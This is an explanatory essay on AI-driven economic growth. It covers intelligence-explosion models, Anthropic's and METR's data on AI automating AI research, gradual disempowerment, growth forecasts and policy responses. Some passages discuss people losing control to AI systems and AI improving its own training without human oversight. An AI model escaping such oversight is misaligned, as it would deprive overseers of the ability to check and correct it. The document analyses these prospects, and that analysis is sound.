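The discussion so far has treated research output as a single quantity, but research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Tadepalli therefore separates improvements in *capability* from improvements in *efficiency*. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

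If efficiency alone improves, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. With unlimited AI labour on a share α of tasks, and all the human researchers working on the rest, research output can be at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what people could produce alone. Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is 0, every task is indispensable in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61.

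| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum research output if σ is 0 | If σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

These ceilings assume unlimited AI labour. If capability improves but efficiency does not, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and research output can't exceed the combined supply of human and AI labour. An explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

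Tadepalli estimates how many times efficiency and capability each double when total research effort doubles. Anything above one is fast enough. He gets 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) by comparing its growth of about 2.5-fold a year with growth of about 2.4-fold a year in AI companies' research staff. For capability, he uses the growth of METR's time horizons and gets 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

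When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He says this isn't the probability of an explosion, and the figure mostly reflects how little anyone knows about efficiency. One of his sources estimates that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year. Another finds an improvement of about 9% a year, excluding gains that depend on using more computing power.

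The estimate could also be wrong in either direction because of what the model leaves out. Tadepalli omits the computing power needed for experiments, which he regards as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so he doesn't test the fourth premise above. He also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, and he leaves out AI that is much better than the best human researchers at judging what to try next. Either full automation or such judgement could make an explosion more likely.

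### What has happened inside AI companies

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence. Its staff divided the company's work on AI models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. The share of work that its model Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

This change may look more abrupt than it is, because a small improvement could be enough to move a whole category from "assists" to "leads", much as it can turn a failed task into a finished one. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

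Suppose AI did that 26% entirely by itself and gave no help with anything else. As a rough estimate from Tadepalli's formula, research output would then grow at most 1.35-fold if σ is 0, or 2.2-fold if σ is 0.61, even with unlimited computing power. The real figure could be higher because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower because people still check what it does.

Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is close to a doubling but very uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026) found that the feedback from AI progress to further AI progress was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

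These findings are compatible. If AI doubles the speed of research once, but the resulting improvements then raise output by less than the difficulty of further progress increases, the company's progress speeds up and then slows. This matches the top row of the numerical example, except that the first doubling is shorter. A measured speed-up shows that the second premise holds but leaves the third open.

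More measurements of current feedback may not settle whether growth will explode. Ord points out that this depends on how feedback changes over time, since weak feedback today could strengthen later and strong feedback could weaken. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, which, unlike rising test scores, would show whether the development cycle was getting shorter.

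### Weak links in the economy

Even if an intelligence explosion happened, most of the economy would still consist of activities other than AI research, and many of these depend on one another. Factories need building permits, drugs need trials, and a restaurant with a perfect booking system still needs a cook. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slowest activities "weak links" and argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that these restrain growth even when other tasks improve very fast.

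A small example shows why. Suppose tasks depend on one another fairly strongly (a σ of 0.5), AI does a share *s* of them, and it makes those tasks *x* times as productive. If everyone else carries on as before, output becomes

1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

times its old level. With *s* at 30%, a tenfold improvement raises output by 37%, and an unlimited one by only 43%. Once AI is much better than people at those tasks, making it better still hardly matters.

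Growth could be faster than this example suggests if people whose work AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks. If they all moved, the limit with *s* at 30% would rise from 1.43 times to 2.04 times the old output, so the speed of growth depends a good deal on how quickly people can retrain. The limit also rises steeply as AI takes over the last tasks. If no workers move, it is 10 times the old output when AI does 90% of tasks and 100 times when it does 99%. Weak links could therefore hold growth down for decades and then let it rise very fast as the last of them disappear.

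The most doubtful premise is that the weak links will remain. Engineers can sometimes remove a slow step instead of speeding it up, as factory owners did when they got rid of overhead shafts. Some links exist only because of laws, which a government could change quickly. For example, if a licensed doctor has to sign every prescription, AI cannot prescribe on its own, however capable it is, until that rule changes. Other links, such as the years it takes to see whether a treatment prevents a disease of old age, are much harder to remove.

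### Slow change to a different society

The arguments so far all connect how fast AI improves with how fast society changes. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even gradual change could end with people permanently losing control of their societies, without any sudden event or any AI system trying to seize power.

One argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI becomes able to replace people in these roles, competition pushes each company or government to use it, even if everyone would prefer that nobody did. People then have less bargaining power, and losing influence in one area makes it harder for them to protect themselves in another. For example, citizens who no longer earn wages may have less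 influence over the laws that govern them.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could spread along a smooth S-curve and still cause a practically irreversible regime change. A country would no longer need its citizens in order to be wealthy.

Oil states offer a partial test of the starting idea, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes. Political scientists have often found that such governments are less democratic, although they dispute how much of this is due to oil. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens for money, but Norway still needs its people to do nearly all of its work.

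A weaker part of the argument is the assumption that people would let this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a reply to this paper and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Jedlička (2026) objects that both include feedbacks that worsen the disruption but leave out those that would slow it, such as people organising in response. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and ways of handling social conflict.

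Resistance may not stop a technology from spreading. When English workers broke machines in 1811–12, the British government sent troops against them and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the machines kept spreading. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. By Jedlička's account, they also expect AI-enhanced security forces to keep any revolt in check. People would therefore become less able to resist as their reasons for resisting grew.

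### Sudden reactions to a slow technology

Jedlička himself proposes that society could change suddenly even if AI does not. He uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Beliefs about AI could have similar effects. He notes that when a company cuts jobs, the public reaction depends less on whether AI was the cause than on whom people blame.

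He calls the extreme case a "social singularity", an abrupt break in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests or delays to new laws don't count. It could come years before the expected technology and might even prevent it. It could also help bring the technology about, if governments raced to build it because they expected it to be decisive.

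Germany's nuclear industry provides a rough precedent. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months. The accident had not damaged any of them, but it had changed people's view of the risk and the risk's political importance. The decision was sudden, but opponents had been campaigning against nuclear power in Germany since the 1970s. The decision also followed a real disaster, whereas Jedlička has in mind a reaction to something that has not yet happened.

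His argument is more useful for showing that such a break is possible than for predicting when one might happen. He gives no threshold at which expectation becomes a social singularity, and he accepts that major upheavals are hard to foresee. Granovetter's model of a crowd partly explains why, since two populations with almost identical attitudes can react in completely different ways.

### Tests of continuity and rupture

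The forecasting test that Makrehchi proposes is one of five for deciding whether AI still behaves like earlier technologies.

| Test | Sign of continuity | Sign of rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple models keep predicting performance | They fail abruptly in many fields |
| Self-improvement | AI needs human oversight to improve itself | AI materially improves its own training, testing or deployment without it |
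| Governance | Audits and incident reports reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data limit progress | Plentiful computing power and artificial data remove the limits |
| Absorption | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

The tests are useful because their results can differ. On the second test, Anthropic's figures support continuity for now because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, but the share of work it leads rose very quickly. On the fifth test, the adoption figures also support continuity because most firms haven't yet used AI.

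The test of resources is less informative than it looks because Tadepalli defines an intelligence explosion as acceleration that continues with a fixed amount of computing power. A shortage of computers would rule one out only if researchers needed more of them for experiments. The test of governance needs a measure of harm that accounts for the growth in AI use, because incidents can become more common even if each use is getting safer.

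Makrehchi expects most uses of AI to be governable, with a small risk of something much worse. He argues that history contains no true singularities, only rapid changes that institutions eventually absorbed, such as printing, industrialisation and nuclear weapons. The record is less comforting than he suggests, because a civilisation that failed to absorb such a change would have left nobody to write its history. Jedlička makes a similar point when he warns against survivorship bias.

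The test of absorption would also miss gradual disempowerment. If schools, courts and employers adapted smoothly by leaving a few more decisions to AI each year, society would pass the test every year. Detecting that kind of change would require checking whether a company or ministry could still take a task back from AI when people were unhappy with the results. That would depend on whether anyone there still knew how to do the task, and whether the organisation could bear the extra cost and still compete.

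## How does the answer change forecasts of transformative AI?

Published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year to an economy that doubles in less than three years. Much of this range comes from differences in the forecasters' methods, which depend on how they think technologies change society.

A forecaster who thinks new technologies mainly sustain existing growth can extrapolate recent growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports that government and private forecasters typically expect American output to grow by 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Someone who sees AI as one more general-purpose technology estimates how many tasks it will improve, by how much and how soon. Someone who thinks growth comes in eras asks how fast the economy would grow in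 the next one, as Hanson did when he forecast an economy that doubles within weeks. Someone who expects a threshold models what happens once AI can replace people at nearly all work, and separately estimates when that will happen.

### From 0.07 points to 30% a year

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known estimate that treats AI like earlier technologies. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, and that firms could profitably use it for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. It would cut labour costs on those tasks by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the tasks' total cost, so the total would fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a total productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu also gave a lower figure of 0.53%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn.

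More generous inputs give larger gains. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists Acemoglu's figures beside a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Karger and colleagues cite two 2024 studies with results in between, one by Francesco Filippucci and colleagues and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

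At the other extreme, Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, defined "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year and found it plausible this century if AI could replace human workers generally. In 2024 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops such AI. The same year, Anton Korinek modelled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

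| Forecast | Growth per year | Economy after ten years, compared with 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points extra | 0.7% larger |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.25–0.6 points extra | 2.5–6% larger |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5–1.3 points extra | 5–14% larger |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points extra | 16% larger |
| Korinek's model | Over 18% in total | Over 4 times as large |
| Davidson's "explosive growth" | Over 30% in total | Over 11 times as large |

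The last column is a rough conversion because most of these forecasts are for productivity, not output. The forecasts also cover different technologies. Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI much like the systems of 2024, while the last two rows assume AI that can do nearly everything people do.

### Do people remain essential?

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) identifies whether production still needs human thinking as the most important assumption. As long as it does, AI is a tool, and the scarcity of human thinking limits how much AI can add to output. Once production can continue without human thinking, growth will probably accelerate until physical capital, such as factories and computers, becomes the new limit.

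Suppose output depends on machines and workers, and doubling the machines alone raises output by 32%. Each further doubling of machines costs twice as much as the last but again adds only 32%, so investment by itself can't keep growth going. If AI and robots can do all the work, doubling the machines doubles output, and the growth rate is

g = s × a − d

where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *a* is the yearly output from each pound's worth of machines, and *d* is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose *s* is 25% and *d* is 5%. If £3 of machines produces £1 of output a year, the economy grows by only 3.3% a year. If £1 of machines produces £1 of output, it grows by 20%. Growth of 30% requires each pound's worth of machines to produce £1.40 a year.

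Replacing people is therefore not enough for explosive growth. Machines must also be cheap relative to what they produce, or AI must keep improving them. But people do not have to disappear from production completely. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that in one recent model, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

Researchers disagree about why forecasts differ so much. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the range largely to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task people can, while most economists don't. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking experts for forecasts under the same assumptions about AI. Even in their "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks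 by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of what very capable AI would do, not of how soon it would arrive.

The two explanations are partly compatible, because O'Neill and colleagues compare published models with different assumptions about AI, while the survey held those assumptions fixed. But the survey shows that people could agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about economic growth. A forecast of 3.5% growth implies that something, such as regulation or a shortage of machines, still limits growth twenty years after AI has overtaken people at most tasks. The economists may be right, or they may have found the scenario hard to take seriously. Their forecasts varied much more for this scenario than for the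 future they expected.

### What quiet statistics can tell us

Whether forecasters expect abrupt or gradual change also affects what they count as evidence. Suppose we give equal weight to three hypotheses: AI never transforms the economy, transforms it gradually, or transforms it after crossing a threshold. We then look at the growth statistics and find no acceleration.

| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Chance of seeing no acceleration so far | New weight |
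|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 33% | 100% | 39% |
| Gradual transformation | 33% | 60% | 24% |
| Threshold transformation | 33% | 95% | 37% |

We calculate the new weights by multiplying each starting weight by the chance in the next column, then scaling the results to add up to 100%. Statistics that show no acceleration count heavily against the gradual path, which should often have produced some by now. They hardly count against the threshold path, because it looks much like no transformation until the threshold is reached.

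The result depends on the 60% figure. A gradualist who remembers how long factories took to benefit from electric motors might instead put the chance that statistics would show little effect from AI so far at 90%. The weights would then be 35%, 32% and 33%, and we would have learned almost nothing. Economists can't yet supply much stronger evidence because any effect of AI on the whole American economy is still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations, as Karger and colleagues note.

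Critics can object that this reasoning makes the threshold view impossible to disprove. If the original test came out the same way five times in a row, with the same probabilities each time, the threshold hypothesis would end with 42% of the weight, more than it started with, because the gradual hypothesis would have fallen to 4%. Someone could keep predicting a sudden transformation for decades and say that every uneventful year was what they expected.

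Forecasters should test the threshold view on something other than economic growth. If the threshold comes from AI improving AI, then before national statistics change, forecasters should see AI doing a growing share of AI research, progress speeding up by more than extra computing power explains, and developers taking less time to produce each new generation of AI. A forecaster who expects a threshold should say in advance how large these changes will be and when they will happen.

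Suppose the chance of seeing such signs by a certain date is 80% under the threshold hypothesis, 50% under the gradual hypothesis and 20% if there is no transformation. Starting from the weights in the table, the probability of the threshold hypothesis rises from 37% to 60% if the signs appear and falls to 15% if they don't. The test works only if people are as willing to lower their estimate as to raise it.

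Some forecasters have made testable predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the research group AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress by early 2026 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but anyone can check the numbers. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the rapid change it fits into its final year would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

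The strongest early sign so far is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed. According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause this. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model also estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model. If they were right, something other than their labour must be limiting the speedup to a doubling, yet METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. The staff may be overestimating their gains. METR's figure is better evidence, though a single boost that later faded would look the same at first.

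### Forecasts before and after METR's report

METR published that finding on 5 November 2026, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of them. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

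The group starts from METR's rough guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The group's full model gives an earlier date, February 2027, but this result is fragile. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. To update the model, the forecasters kept only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate, so the new date comes from rare runs of a model that had just made a poor forecast. When they kept only runs that also showed a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later. They say they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

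The threshold is also hard to determine. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the milestone was AI that can replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo had thought this would require a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that reaching any finite time horizon necessarily means coding is fully automated. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

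These methods extend fairly smooth trends and add feedback, without assuming a sudden leap in AI's abilities, so change that is continuous in the laboratory can still be very abrupt for everyone else. Paul Christiano, who defended gradual progress in the earlier debate with Yudkowsky, now expects very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause, as thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. This forecast is consistent with his old argument, which was that progress would be smooth, not that it would be slow. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small errors in estimating an acceleration can greatly change the predicted date.

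Respondents to the economic survey expected more continuity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's post about it, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they included 69 leading economists, as well as AI experts, forecasters with accurate records, and members of the public. The typical respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year. The economists relied on past growth rates and on how slowly earlier general-purpose technologies spread. The survey ended in February 2026, so no respondent had seen METR's report, which might have changed their views of AI more than their views of the economy.

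Surveys of AI researchers are harder to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted and RAND researchers checked, compares answers to two questions from a 2023 survey. The median researcher gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of fully automating labour only by 2116. Slow adoption may explain some of this 69-year gap, but the report attributes part of it to how the questions were worded.

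The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international panel of experts, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. This range is less useful for fixing a date, but it does not depend on the recent trend continuing.

### The trouble with laws of acceleration

Some forecasts of transformative AI rely on a supposed law of history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that new technologies keep starting steeper curves, so progress as a whole grows exponentially. He traces this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and extends it to a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

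In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini argue that such forecasts depend on beliefs about history that technical expertise can't establish. A forecaster has to assume that the same process has operated throughout and will continue. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks those data points may lie on the middle of one large S-curve. Early data can't easily settle this, since logistic growth at 5% of its ceiling is only 5% slower than exponential growth would be. The choice of milestones is also a problem, because people know more about recent inventions than ancient ones, so almost any list of great events will have more near the present.

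S-curves don't reliably predict how a technology will spread, either. In 2005 Modis fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72%. Use in the United States has since reached about 92%. He had to estimate the ceiling from the growth so far, before he could know what people would later use the internet for.

Fisher and Severini suggest that the future depends on whether innovations outpace bottlenecks. They cite a 2020 finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which means society has to double its research effort over the same period to keep growth steady. If AI increases effective research effort faster than that, and nothing else holds research back, growth should accelerate. Researchers can therefore measure at least part of what is in dispute, although Fisher and Severini doubt that the underlying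 questions will ever be fully answered. Their warning about extrapolation also applies to the new forecasts for 2027, which project about a year of unusually fast progress at one company.

They also warn that companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first, which can help make the belief come true. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending isn't independent evidence that the forecasts are right.

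### Will milder effects give warning?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether lesser transformations usually come before radical ones. They point out that each of the two great revolutions seems to have started with the help of one important technology: domesticated plants for agriculture and steam power for industry. But they don't know why steam led to so much more than electricity did. Even when a milder effect comes first, it may not be recognisable as a warning, since steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1830.

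A warning about AI is more likely to appear inside the companies that build it than in the economy, and even there, people may disagree about whether it has appeared. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but says they may already have crossed the early-warning threshold the company had set for risks from automated research. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic had the right to redact the review. Governments could therefore miss the warning if they wait for obvious signs in employment or growth, or if they rely on what companies choose to publish.

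### Policies for either path

If change is gradual, governments can respond to problems as they appear. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72% of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, compared with 37% for a universal basic income and 14% for a job guarantee. Retraining makes sense if the new job lasts much longer than the course. If AI automates most office work within two or three years, many people would finish their training just as the jobs they had trained for disappeared.

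Slower adoption is also more valuable if change is gradual. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a model by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society does best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and its users don't bear all of them. Gradual adoption gives people time to discover the harms. But it helps less if the worst harms appear only beyond a threshold, or arise inside AI companies before most people use the technology.

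If AI changes society abruptly once it crosses a threshold, the important measures have to be ready in advance. In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues favour safety measures that developers can add to current systems quickly, because they think powerful AI could arrive by 2030. They also think AI might have to do more of the safety research if progress accelerates. This would help people keep up, but they would then depend on the systems they were trying to check.

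Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers in advance for reconsidering plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI work in August. That isn't quite the same measure, but it suggests the second trigger could be close if the share keeps rising. Regular reports to a regulator would let governments check such triggers without publishing commercial secrets. Governments could also pass laws now that automatically raise unemployment benefits if employment falls sharply. Neither policy would cost much if AI spreads slowly.

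An industry-wide pause is a much larger bet. Lifland and colleagues want one soon, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies aren't on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If they are right about 2027, waiting for firmer evidence could leave too little time to act. If AI instead spreads as slowly as electricity did, a long pause would delay new medicines and higher incomes. Growth statistics would look much the same in both cases when governments had to decide.
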